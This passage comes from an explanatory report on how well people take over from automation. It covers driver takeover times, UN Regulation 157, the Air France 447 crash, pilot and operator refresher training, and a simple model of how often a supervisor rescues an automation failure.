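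Takeover times from real cars can be falsely reassuring. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported, and took the difference from the simulator average as a sign that real cars and simulators can give very different results. But the manufacturers' drivers were testing automated cars and had to watch the road as part of their job. Their times show how fast an attentive person can respond, but are a poor guide to how fast someone who has been watching a film would respond.

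### Why the slowest drivers matter more than the average

Even when the average takeover takes 2.7 seconds, some drivers can run out of time if they are given only 7 seconds, because takeover times usually include some that are much longer than average.

In one experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues, younger drivers who had been reading took an average of 3.61 seconds to respond to a takeover request, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If the times follow a lognormal distribution, half of these drivers respond within 3.2 seconds, but about one in 20 takes more than 7 seconds and about one in 125 takes more than 10.

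Conditions that raise the average takeover time also tend to spread the times out. Across the studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the average and the standard deviation. A distraction that adds one second to the average may therefore add several seconds for the slowest people.

The most dangerous cases may not appear in experiments. A driver who has fallen asleep could need longer to take over than anyone in a study of 40 alert volunteers. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis cannot be used to estimate crash risk or recommend a safe time budget.

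### What drivers do after they take control

A driver can respond to a takeover request well within the time available and still crash. In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) recruited 118 people aged 20 to 60 and analysed results from 113. The simulated car drove itself at 110 km/h behind another vehicle while the driver read text on a side screen. The text stopped, and two seconds later the vehicle in front changed lanes, revealing a stationary car. The driver received a takeover request 8 seconds before the simulated car would reach the stationary one, while two faster cars were approaching in the other lane.

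Fifty of the 113 drivers hit something, most often the first of the two faster cars. That car was visible in the mirror when the takeover request came, but three seconds later it was in the driver's blind spot. A driver who looked only at the obstacle during those seconds could steer around it promptly and hit a car they did not know was there. After the test, the drivers marked the other vehicles they remembered on a diagram, and those who avoided a collision remembered the traffic better.

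The collision rate shows that 8 seconds, about three times the average takeover time, can be too short when the driver has to understand the surrounding traffic. It does not show how often takeovers go wrong on real roads, because the researchers designed the scenario so that about half of the drivers would fail.

Drivers did much better in an easier test. For *Automation Aftereffects* (2022), Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues had 17 Volvo employees drive a real car round a test track. A hidden driver in the back seat imitated the automation while the participant played a game on a tablet. The car travelled at 60 to 70 km/h, and the takeover request came 9 to 11 seconds before it reached a simulated road-work zone marked with cones. Nobody crashed, and the drivers began steering no later than they had when driving by hand. After automation, they drove slightly faster and accelerated harder,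 whether it had lasted 4.5 minutes or 14.

These drivers had already driven through the cones twice manually, and there was no other traffic. The lower speed and longer time budget would also have helped. The experiment is good evidence that people can manage a familiar, announced takeover when they have ample time, but it does not show how they would cope with an unfamiliar one.

Situation awareness may also affect the speed of a takeover differently from its quality. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 drivers, who had 7 seconds to avoid a collision ahead. Drivers responded faster when they had better situation awareness. The quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity, the difference between what drivers can handle and what the situation demands.

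Part of that relationship may come from the questionnaires. Drivers rated both their own capacity and their performance after each takeover, so someone who was pleased with the result may have rated both highly. The distinction is still useful for an examiner, because a driver in heavy traffic may see every car and yet have too little attention left to choose a gap and steer smoothly into it.

### What experience changes

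Experience seems to improve how well drivers take over more than how quickly they start. According to Schnebelen and colleagues, earlier studies consistently found that experienced drivers took over better than inexperienced ones but had similar takeover times.

One possible reason is that experienced drivers understand the traffic sooner. Some researchers test this by checking whether drivers anticipate a hidden hazard, such as a pedestrian who might step out from behind a parked van. Wright, Samuel and colleagues (2016), in *Are experienced drivers quicker to regain full situation awareness*, describe an earlier experiment of this kind with drivers aged 18 to 22. After a period of automated driving, these drivers needed at least 8 seconds to anticipate hazards as well as people who had been driving throughout.

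Wright's team then gave middle-aged drivers an alert 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* (Wright, Samuel and colleagues, 2016) reports that this group anticipated more hazards overall and regained normal awareness faster than the younger drivers had. The groups differed in age as well as experience, so greater caution among the older drivers could explain part of the gap. An alert that gives an experienced driver enough time may still come too late for someone who has just passed the driving test.

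How people drive by hand may also help predict how they take over. De Winter, Verschoor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Once a driver, always a driver* with 38 Porsche employees, half of them aged 20 or younger. The employees first drove a simulator by hand, following other cars, changing lanes and negotiating bends and narrow stretches. In a later session, usually on another day, they watched a comedy series while the car drove itself at 130 km/h. They had to take over six times to avoid road works, with 5, 7 or 20 seconds' notice.

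Drivers who had left longer gaps when driving by hand also took over more cautiously. They slowed down more (the correlation between gap and minimum speed was −0.45) and generally kept a larger margin from the road works. Drivers who changed lanes more gradually by hand also did so after a takeover (a correlation of 0.66). More experienced drivers tended to change lanes more gradually, but most of these relationships remained after de Winter and colleagues controlled for experience.

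How soon drivers put their hands on the wheel was only weakly related to how they drove manually. A single reaction time is an unreliable measure of a person, and quickly grabbing the wheel is close to a reflex. Watching someone drive manually may therefore help an examiner predict whether they will brake or change lanes in a takeover, but not how soon they will respond.

The correlations are uncertain, since with about 35 people a true correlation anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7 could produce an observed 0.45. They also describe driving style more than skill, since slowing down is sensible if there is a car in the blind spot but can be dangerous if a lorry is close behind.

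Tests of mental ability may add some information about who will take over safely. Schnebelen and colleagues gave their 113 drivers attention and memory tests and looked for the combination of factors that best predicted a takeover without a collision. The strongest predictor of success was the ability to remember a sequence of positions on a grid, followed by the ability to keep a mouse cursor on a moving ball and then by distance driven per year. The selected predictors did not include age or years since passing the driving test.

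Drivers who scored one standard deviation above the average on the memory test had 57% higher odds of success than drivers with an average score. The researchers describe this as a change in probability, but their type of model estimates odds. A driver with the group's average 56% chance of success would have about a 66% chance with the higher memory score, or about 61% with an extra 17,600 km of driving a year instead.

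Surprisingly, drivers who were better at ignoring distractions and stopping a response were more likely to crash. They may have concentrated so well on the reading task that they found it harder to stop reading. The researchers did not track the drivers' eyes, so this explanation is a guess.

The tests are also too inaccurate for deciding who may supervise a car. The final model classified 71% of the drivers correctly, but predicting success for everyone would have been right for 56%. Of the 70 people it predicted would succeed, 20 had a collision. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers chose the best of 32,767 combinations of measures and have not yet tested the model on new drivers.

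### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

SAE International's definition of Level 3 does not specify how much notice a driver should get. Under UN Regulation 157, which sets the approval rules for automated lane keeping systems in many countries, the car must bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond to a takeover request. It must normally wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins stopping, but it can begin immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure.

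The first version of the regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments adopted in 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and kept the 10 seconds. In that time, a car travels about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h.

| Speed | Distance in the average takeover time of 2.72 s | Distance in 10 s | Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 45 m | 167 m | 35 m |
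| 130 km/h | 98 m | 361 m | 163 m |

The last column assumes the strongest braking the regulation normally allows for such a stop. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before that point even if the driver never responds. If the car keeps its speed for the full 10 seconds before braking, the request has to come about 200 metres ahead of that point at 60 km/h and more than 520 metres ahead at 130 km/h.

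This is possible when a map shows where the motorway ends, but the system cannot respond to a fallen load until its sensors detect it. If the sensors have a range of 250 metres, the car will reach the load in 15 seconds at 60 km/h but in only 7 seconds at 130 km/h. The regulation therefore requires the system to issue a takeover request as soon as it detects an unplanned event, and to brake or steer by itself if a collision is imminent.

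The 10 seconds are longer than most of the budgets researchers have recommended, and longer than the 8 seconds young drivers needed to regain awareness. But they are not directly comparable with the budgets in most experiments. A driver in the Schnebelen experiment who did nothing for 8 seconds would hit the stationary car, whereas under the regulation the car should be slowing to a stop if the driver has done nothing for 10 seconds.

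That protection helps drivers who respond too late, but it may not help those who respond too soon, because the system that would have stopped the car switches off when a driver takes control. Someone who takes over after two seconds and changes lanes without looking could be in more danger than someone who is still asleep. To find out whether 10 seconds is enough, a regulator needs to study how well people drive after taking over, as well as how many respond in time.

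### Air France 447

More time does not help a supervisor who cannot work out what is wrong. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The crew had 4 minutes and 23 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the impact, about 26 times the 10 seconds in Regulation 157, but they did not identify the problem.

France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders and published its final report in 2012. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected because the airspeed readings no longer agreed, and the flight controls lost some of their protections against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Two co-pilots were at the controls while the captain rested.

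| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened | Skill the moment required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The aircraft began to roll, and the co-pilot who was flying corrected the roll but also raised the nose | Making small, accurate control movements at high altitude |
| About 10 s | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speed readings | Connecting the symptom with the procedure for unreliable airspeed |
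| 10 to 45 s | The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed | Monitoring pitch and altitude, and correcting the other pilot |
| 46 s | The stall warning began to sound continuously | Recognising an approaching stall and lowering the nose |
| About 1 min 35 s | The captain returned as the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | Rebuilding situation awareness and diagnosing the stall |
| About 3 min 35 s | The co-pilot who was flying said that he had been holding the nose up for some time | Telling the others early what he was doing |
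| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hit the sea | |

The crew detected the first problem quickly but did not carry out the airspeed procedure, which called for setting a known combination of pitch and engine power. The blockages cleared within about a minute, but by then the aircraft had a different and worse problem. Nobody on the flight deck said aloud that the aircraft had stalled, and the crew never kept the nose down long enough to recover.

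The aircraft's warnings and displays made the diagnosis harder. The stall warning stopped when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers treated the readings as invalid. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, so the right action seemed to make things worse. The flight director also reappeared at times with commands that may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. To make sense of this, the crew would have needed to understand how the warning worked as well as how the aircraft flew.

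The captain's return shows how hard it is to join an emergency part-way through. He had nearly 11,000 flying hours, but he had missed the climb that caused the stall. He found the altitude falling fast, contradictory signals and two colleagues who could not explain them. He had almost three minutes left, and needed to diagnose the problem correctly while the aircraft was still high enough to recover.

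The BEA found that neither co-pilot had practised manual handling or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, so they may never have acquired the skill. It recommended regular, compulsory exercises in manual flying, including approaches to a stall and recovery at high altitude.

Later writers have often presented the crash as a case of skill erosion, which is a stronger claim. Because of automation, the co-pilots had probably done little hand flying at high altitude, so erosion may have contributed, but the BEA had no earlier test showing that they ever had the skill.

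## Keeping the supervisor's skills in practice

Manual exercises like those the BEA recommended can take place during ordinary work or in a simulator. Supervisors can also rehearse a procedure in their heads, take a test, predict what the automation will do next, or take a task back from it for a while. These methods exercise different skills, and some carry risks.

### Working by hand on ordinary days

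Bainbridge's simplest proposal was to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. This gives them frequent practice on the real equipment and shows them how the process is behaving that day. But mistakes have real consequences, so managers will choose quiet periods for the practice, when operators learn little about handling a fault.

Rules about recent experience don't guarantee this kind of practice. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) reports that US pilots can go up to six months without flying before they lose the right to fly on instruments. A limit on inactivity does little to maintain the skills of an airline pilot who flies every week with the autopilot on.

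*Flightpath Management* (2022), a non-binding advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), encourages airlines to let pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially entire flights. The FAA recommends that the captain decide case by case, after considering the weather, the traffic, the time of day, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. It advises against blanket rules such as never flying by hand at night. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. Few airlines could produce such evidence, because estimates of forgetting vary so widely.

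Long-haul flights often carry extra pilots so that the crew can take turns resting, which leaves some pilots with few chances to take off or land. The FAA wants airlines to make sure these pilots also get regular time at the controls.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious in its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also only advice. EASA supports hand flying on ordinary flights "when feasible", but wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully and write them into their manuals. Some European airlines require full automation at all times except take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

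The disagreement is partly about numbers that nobody has. Hand flying on ordinary flights makes flying safer overall if

n × r < p × (m₀ − m₁)

Practice is worthwhile when nr < p(m₀ − m₁), where n is the number of practice approaches a pilot flies each year and r is the added chance of a serious error on each one. The chance that the pilot will need to fly by hand that year is p, and m₀ and m₁ are the chances of a serious error when that happens, without and with practice. Suppose a pilot flies 20 practice approaches a year, has a 2% chance of needing the skill, and cuts the chance of a serious error from 5% to 2% by practising. The benefit is 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006, so the practice is worthwhile only if each approach adds a risk of less than 0.00003, or about 1 in 33,000. In a simulator r is zero, so it makes sense to practise the most dangerous manoeuvres there.

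### Pilots who avoid the practice

EASA recommends using flight-data monitoring to identify the drawbacks of hand flying. An airline analyses recordings from its flights and looks for departures from normal precision. This monitoring may discourage pilots from practising hand flying.

Sunjoo Advani, president of the company International Development of Technology, presented a survey on manual flying skills at a training conference in 2025. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), respondents said pilots are afraid that if they stray outside the limits while flying by hand, they will show up in the data as "the bad guys". Respondents also said that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand flying on passenger flights, and that less experienced pilots practise it less than experienced ones.

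The survey covered only 22 or 23 airlines (Halldale gives both numbers), and the respondents were heads of training, training managers and chief pilots. Their comments show that managers have noticed the fear, but not how many pilots share it. About 30% of respondents admitted that they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. With 23 airlines, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%, even if the airlines were a random sample. All the European respondents said they did know how proficient their pilots were, but Advani doubted some of those answers.

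Advani also described recordings from an airline outside Europe, where 25% to 30% of pilots used a significant amount of rudder after disconnecting the autopilot on the approach. Their landings were not necessarily bad enough for the monitoring to flag. The recordings come from only one airline and there are no earlier figures for comparison, so they show imprecise flying but don't establish a decline.

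If nervous and inexperienced pilots leave the autopilot on, recordings of hand-flown approaches will come mostly from confident pilots. An airline could conclude that hand flying is safe for everyone even though the pilots who most need practice have hardly tried it. Airlines could reduce the problem by not using data from practice approaches in disciplinary decisions, and by checking who is practising as well as how precisely they fly.

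### What counts as flying by hand

A pilot can switch off the autopilot and still leave much of the work to computers. For example, a pilot who follows the flight director mainly has to keep the aircraft's symbol lined up with the director's commands. The table shows how much a pilot practises in different settings.

| What the pilot switches off | What the pilot practises | What computers still do |
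|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Moving the controls to match the flight director | Work out the steering, set the thrust and keep track of the route |
| Autopilot and automatic throttle | The same, and setting the thrust | Work out the steering and keep track of the route |
| Autopilot, automatic throttle and flight director | Reading the basic instruments and deciding how to steer | Keep track of the route and show it on a map |
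| All of these, and the map and flight management computer | Keeping track of the aircraft's position and what comes next | Very little |

A logbook entry of "flown by hand" could mean any of these. The pilots in the Boeing 747 experiment reported moderate recent experience of flying without the autopilot, but Werfelman notes that they had very little with the flight director also off. They had the most trouble with the combination in the bottom row. The FAA recommends hand flying with different combinations of these systems, so that pilots do not just repeat the easiest one.

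Drivers can make the same mistake. A driver who switches off lane keeping but leaves the car to control its speed practises steering but not braking or judging gaps.

### Simulators and familiar faults

In a simulator, people can practise failures that would be too dangerous to create on purpose. According to ICAO's *Pilot Training Improvements to Address Automation Dependency*, a paper that the United States and three other countries presented in 2019, the exercises that US airline pilots must fly by hand in an advanced simulator include slow flight, recovery from a bounced landing, recovery from a full stall and flight without reliable airspeed. The last two are close to what the crew of flight 447 faced.

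Bainbridge thought that operators could learn the basic behaviour of a process on a very primitive simulator, but that they need a highly realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Pictures of a control panel are enough to teach people to recognise faults from steady readings, but to recognise faults from changing readings, they need a simulator that shows the changes. Advani points out that even expensive simulators are forgiving and lack the real weather, changing traffic, fatigue and surprise of ordinary flights.

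Repetition is a more serious weakness. If every session includes the same engine failure at the same point, pilots can memorize the session without learning the skill. This may be why refresher training did not help the 747 pilots deal with puzzling instrument readings. The FAA also warns that well-known exercises may not reveal a pilot's true skill. It suggests, among other things, unexpectedly telling pilots to fly the last 20 miles to the runway by eye, with no flight director, automatic throttle or guidance from controllers.

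The FAA also advises examiners not to stop an exercise too early. Suppose the motor that trims the aircraft's nose up or down runs uncontrollably and the pilots cannot fix it. Many pilots could steady the aircraft with the memorised first steps, but they would still have to diagnose the fault, work through checklists, talk to controllers and land an aircraft that is hard to control. An exercise that ends when the aircraft is steady tests only the part pilots have probably memorised.

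Bainbridge argued for teaching general strategies rather than specific responses because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She thought it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. A trainer can still surprise operators with known faults that they have not seen before. Operators can then practise stabilising the system, cross-checking readings and ruling out causes one by one, which would help with many different faults.

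### Four kinds of refresher

Simulators are expensive, so it would be useful if people could keep their skills by rehearsing mentally or taking a written test. Kluge and Frank (2014), in *Counteracting skill decay*, compared four refreshers in two experiments with 68 people each. The participants learned to start up a simulated process plant.

In one experiment, some people practised the plant start-up again and others demonstrated it as a test. Both refreshers preserved the skill, but people found the demonstration more mentally demanding. In the other experiment, some people went through the steps without operating the plant (symbolic rehearsal) and others took a test of their knowledge of the procedure. Both groups remembered the procedure but became moderately worse at carrying it out.

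In a larger follow-up, *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) trained 240 engineering students on a simulated waste-water plant and analysed the results of 226. The basic start-up had 13 steps, such as opening a valve and waiting for a tank to fill, and the students had three or four minutes to complete it. They trained for two hours in the first week. In the second week, three quarters had a refresher of about 30 minutes, and in the third week everyone had to start the plant without help.

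The task had three versions, each with 80 students. In one, the steps always came in the same order. In another, the last steps depended on a temperature. In the third, students had to run two sequences at once. The table shows the average number of mistakes on the final test as a share of all possible mistakes.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on a temperature | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
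| Four more start-ups, with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One start-up as a test, without the manual | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Practice had the best results in every column. Across the three versions combined, it led to significantly fewer mistakes than the test did, and the test and symbolic rehearsal were about equal. But the students who practised started the plant four times and could look up the right answer, while those who took the test had one attempt without the manual. The experiment therefore doesn't show that practice is better than testing for the same number of attempts.

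Counting mistakes also misses an important difference in output. When the steps depended on a temperature, the students who had taken the test and those who had rehearsed symbolically made the same share of mistakes, but the tested group's plants produced an average of 160 litres of purified gas and the rehearsal group's less than one litre. The rehearsal group used nearly all of the four minutes allowed, so many of these students may have known what to do but done it too slowly. If a supervisor has limited time to act, the pass criterion should include whether the plant started in time.

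Frank and Kluge conclude that a skill test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time, although it led to more mistakes than practice. That choice might suit a plant where mistakes only waste material, but it is harder to justify where mistakes can injure people. Frank and Kluge compared each student's best attempt in the first week with the first attempt in the third, which exaggerates how much the students forgot. The comparison between refreshers does not have this problem.

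All the students were beginners, and they went only two weeks without regular practice. Experienced operators who go a year between start-ups might benefit either more or less from a refresher. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), where Frank and Kluge did this work, reports that even minor refreshers have an effect, and that people with more ability, motivation and experience tend to retain complex skills longer.

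Short refreshers work, possibly because people rarely lose a well-learned skill altogether. According to the theory that Frank and Kluge adopt, the skill stays in memory but becomes harder to retrieve, and a refresher restores access to it.

### Predicting what the automation will do next

Supervisors spend most of their time watching, so it would help if watching could also be practice. The FAA describes flight path monitoring as comparing the actual path with the expected one. To do this, a pilot must have an expected path in mind, which someone who only glances at the display to check that nothing is flashing may not have.

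In active monitoring, the supervisor predicts the automation's next step and then checks the prediction. A pilot might say that the aircraft will start to level off at 6,000 feet in about a minute. A driver approaching a slip road might predict that the car will slow down for a merging lorry. If the prediction is wrong, either the automation is doing something unexpected or the supervisor's mental model needs correcting, and it is useful to discover either problem before an emergency.

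Pilots have many errors to catch in this way. The FAA cites a sample from the airline industry in which pilots failed to notice 44% of the errors that they or others had made in entering data or using automated systems. An aircraft following a wrong instruction can look normal to someone who has not worked out where it should be going.

Making people record what they see is not enough. Bainbridge points out that operators can write numbers in a log without noticing what they are. Predictions can also become a formality. If a car keeps its lane and speed 95% of the time, a driver who always predicts "no change" will be right 95% of the time. A trainer should therefore score only predictions made when the automation might reasonably do more than one thing.

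Prediction probably exercises the cognitive skills that faded most in the 747 pilots, and it requires almost no resources. This is consistent with Casner and colleagues' explanation for the loss, but they did not test prediction as a training method. It also provides no practice at steering or at working quickly under pressure.

### Returning a task for ten minutes

Another way to restore attention is to give the supervisor the task back for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, using a flight simulation like the one in Parasuraman's earlier complacency experiment. Automation again handled the engine instruments, and participants had three 30-minute sessions.

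In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to take it over. The comparison groups left it to the automation throughout. All the groups caught few failures during the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the first two groups caught significantly more failures than before, even though the automation was running the task again.

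This is encouraging because the manual work took only a ninth of the total time. But the experiment ended about 40 minutes after people handed the task back, so it does not show how long the benefit would last. It also does not show whether the ten minutes improved their skill at the task or simply reminded them to look at it. A review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found wider support for automation that adjusts how much it does. These systems improved people's performance and their understanding of the automation, but only limited research showed that they also helped people recognise failures.

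Returning the task only to people who need it may be more efficient, but it requires identifying them. Parasuraman and colleagues could count how many failures each person missed because they had arranged the failures themselves. A car that goes wrong once in two years produces too few failures to compare people this way, so an employer or carmaker would need to plant failures or use a substitute measure such as eye tracking. Making the real automation fail more often would be a poor solution because, as Bainbridge warns, operators would stop trusting it.

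Every return of control to the supervisor is a takeover and carries some of the same dangers. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory warns that badly managed transitions can be catastrophic in high-stakes settings. People also need time to switch from monitoring to controlling, even when they choose the moment. Scheduled returns should therefore happen in quiet conditions, with plenty of notice, and last long enough for the person to settle into the task.

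### Better displays or better-trained drivers

Airlines and power companies can require their staff to train in simulators, but nobody can require this of most drivers. Downes notes that pilots retrain and requalify when an aircraft gets new automation, while drivers do not have to update or test their skills when they start using an automated car.

George Nasser and Ben Morrison, the psychologists who ran the Macquarie University driving experiment, favor better displays over training courses. Nasser argues that it isn't realistic to expect people to take a course whenever they buy a car with new features. In their review of earlier research, they found that the best way to support accurate mental models and good takeovers was to give drivers continuous, easily understood information about what the system is doing and where its limits are. A display also reaches every driver on every trip,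 including those who would never take a course. This matters because, as Morrison points out, a driver may have only seconds to respond when a pilot would have minutes.

However, a display depends on information from the car. If the car's software has low confidence in its estimate of the lane's position, the display can show that. If the software mistakes an old line for the new one with high confidence, the display will look normal when the driver needs a warning. Bainbridge raised a different concern, that operators may learn little about a process if a display presents the information so well that they don't have to think about it. Displays also don't give drivers practice at steering or braking.

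The evidence for training drivers is also limited. Lessons led to faster takeovers in the experiment with 48 new drivers, but nobody checked whether the benefit lasted. Still, training can cover failures the car does not detect. China's training requirement for carmakers also suggests that a course for buyers is more realistic than Nasser thinks, although it does not show that the training works.

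Nasser gives the example of a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which the car failed to detect a lorry crossing its path and the driver did not intervene. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot had been on, the driver's hands had been on the wheel for only 25 seconds. Nasser blames an incomplete understanding of the system's limits, which either a clearer display or a lesson might have corrected. But if the driver knew the limits and had stopped paying attention, a test of knowledge would not have revealed the problem.

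Testing can identify drivers whom neither a display nor a course has helped. The best evidence for it is indirect and comes from new drivers, who crash somewhat more often if they fail hazard perception tests. There seems to be no trial showing that regular retesting makes drivers safer supervisors. Until there is, the most sensible approach is probably to require good displays in every car, add a short practical course when someone first uses the automation, and encourage regular driving by hand. Twenty minutes of manual motorway driving each week would add up to about 17 hours a year, at no greater risk than driving an ordinary car.

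### A sample yearly plan

The plan below is an unvalidated example for a long-haul airline pilot. It combines the methods so that each type of skill gets the practice most likely to preserve it.

| Skill | Method | How often | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Arrivals and landings by hand with the flight director off, on suitable flights or in a simulator | Monthly | In a simulator, stays within one dot of the correct path down to the runway |
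| Keeping track of the flight | Simulator arrival using radio beacons, without the flight management computer | Every three months | Makes no significant error in course, altitude or heading |
| Emergency procedures | Mental rehearsal, followed by carrying out the procedure in a simulator | Rehearsal monthly, simulator every three months | Completes every critical step in order and in time, without a prompt |
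| Diagnosis | Unannounced simulator faults, including at least one the pilot has not practised | Every six months | Keeps the aircraft under control, cross-checks the instruments and finds the cause or a safe way to continue |
| Monitoring | Predicting the automation's next step, plus a planted error in a long, quiet simulator session | Predictions on every flight, planted error every six months | Notices the error before the aircraft leaves its assigned path |
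| Complete takeover | Unexpected loss of the autopilot, continuing until landing | Yearly | Takes control without a dangerous deviation, explains the situation correctly and lands safely |

The examiner should score the first attempt in each session and then use the rest of the session for practice. The next interval for that skill should be shorter if the pilot fails, and can be longer if the pilot passes comfortably several times in a row.

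A plant operator could follow a similar plan, replacing the landings with a short period of manual control and the beacon arrival with a rarely used start-up procedure. The operator would pass the start-up only if the plant was running properly within the time allowed. Drivers could do the manual driving and the predictions on their own, but they would need someone else to arrange the unexpected faults and score the results.

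## Deciding how much to rely on the supervisor

Even a supervisor who practises regularly will not handle every automation failure. Anyone who depends on that supervisor needs a rough idea of how many failures will go unhandled, and of what to do if that is too many.

### The chance of a rescue

To rescue the situation after a failure, a supervisor has to notice it, choose the right action and carry it out before it is too late. The chance of a rescue is therefore

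R = P(notices) × P(right action, if they notice) × P(in time, if they notice and choose correctly)

Suppose a supervisor notices 90% of failures, chooses the right action for 80% of those, and acts in time in 90% of the cases where the choice was right. R is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65. More than a third of all failures go unrescued, even though the supervisor succeeds at each step at least 80% of the time.

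If the automation fails once every F hours, the average time between unrescued failures is F / (1 − R). The table shows how this time changes if the automation becomes more reliable and the supervisor becomes less reliable because they have less practice and less reason to watch.

| Time between failures | Failures rescued | Time between unrescued failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 65% | 28,000 hours |
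| 100,000 hours | 65% | 284,000 hours |
| 100,000 hours | 30% | 143,000 hours |
| 20,000 hours | 30% | 29,000 hours |

If rescues fall to 30%, making the automation ten times as reliable improves safety by a factor of five rather than ten, and making it only twice as reliable barely improves safety.

Whether 28,000 hours between unrescued failures is long enough depends on whether one is considering a single driver or a whole fleet. A driver who uses the automation for 300 hours a year would expect one such failure in about 95 years. A carmaker with 100,000 such drivers would expect more than 1,000 a year, though not all of these failures would end in a crash.

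Supervisors can also cause accidents by taking over when nothing is wrong. Suppose a driver takes over needlessly once every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 of these takeovers causes a crash. That adds 0.1 crashes per 10,000 hours. In the first row of the table, the driver rescues 0.65 failures in the same period, so supervision is clearly worthwhile if most unrescued failures are serious. In the third row, the driver rescues only 0.03, and the car would be safer if the driver never took over.

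### Measuring the three chances together

Multiplying the detection rate from one study by the takeover time from another can give a badly wrong result, because each step affects the next. In an earlier example, about 95% of drivers who had been reading responded within 7 seconds of a takeover request. If the automation fails silently and a driver needs 3 seconds to notice, only 4 seconds remain, and on the same assumptions about 67% respond in time. An examiner should also measure speed only among drivers who chose a safe action, since a quick takeover can be careless.

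The type of failure also matters. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) compared four levels of automation in each of two simulator experiments at the University of Southampton. The participants, mostly students, also had to press buttons when symbols on the screen changed.

In the first experiment, 24 people drove through a town four times, once by hand, once with automated steering at junctions, once with automated steering and speed at junctions, and once with both automated throughout. In the sessions with automated speed, the car twice slowed to 11 km/h as it approached a red light, then switched off the automation without warning 12 to 20 metres before the junction. Ten people ran at least one red light when the automation worked only at junctions, and eight did when it worked throughout. Four did when driving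 by hand, although they had to stop for more red lights themselves.

Yet almost everyone avoided a pedestrian or dog that walked into the road. The only collision happened on a stretch where the driver was already steering and braking manually. A car moving slowly towards a red light is easier to overlook than a person in front of it, so a supervisor's detection rate for one kind of failure may not apply to another.

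In the second experiment, 27 other people controlled both steering and speed, only one of the two, or neither. In one test, the car in front braked hard from 50 km/h, and the automation switched off.

| What the automation controlled | Average gap to the car in front | Average time to brake | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 m | 1.53 s | 0 |
| Steering | 41 m | 1.79 s | 0 |
| Speed | 23 m | 1.29 s | 5 |
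| Steering and speed | 21 m | 1.01 s | 0 |

If both cars brake equally hard, the driver behind has to start braking within the time it takes to cover the gap. At 50 km/h, that is 2.9 seconds for a gap of 40 metres but only 1.7 seconds for 23 metres. Drivers who controlled their own speed could brake later because they had left more room. A fast reaction is therefore weak evidence of safety if the automation has used up most of the margin.

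People braked fastest with the most automation, so this experiment does not support a simple rule that more automation slows people's responses. But the participants knew that the automation could fail, and had to intervene about once every three minutes. When a stop sign appeared on the screen, they braked within about a second on average. De Winter and colleagues cite another experiment in which drivers took 3.5 seconds to respond to an unexpected automation failure. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres in the extra 2.5 seconds. A realistic value of R therefore has to be measured using failures that surprise the supervisor.

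### More automation, fewer rescues?

Researchers call the pattern in the earlier table the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies that compared degrees of automation. More automation generally improved performance and reduced workload while it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more automation tended to do worse and to have poorer situation awareness.

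The team measured these trends with a rank correlation, which is 1 if more automation always goes with better performance and −1 if it always goes with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after people had to resume the task by hand. Only nine studies measured performance after this return to manual work, and five of them found a decline. The analysis used only the order of the results, not their size, so there is no percentage to put into the formula for R.

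The decline seemed much steeper when automation went beyond gathering and analysing information and began choosing what to do, possibly because people who still make the decisions have to keep track of what is going on. In studies that included this shift, the correlation for manual performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured that performance.

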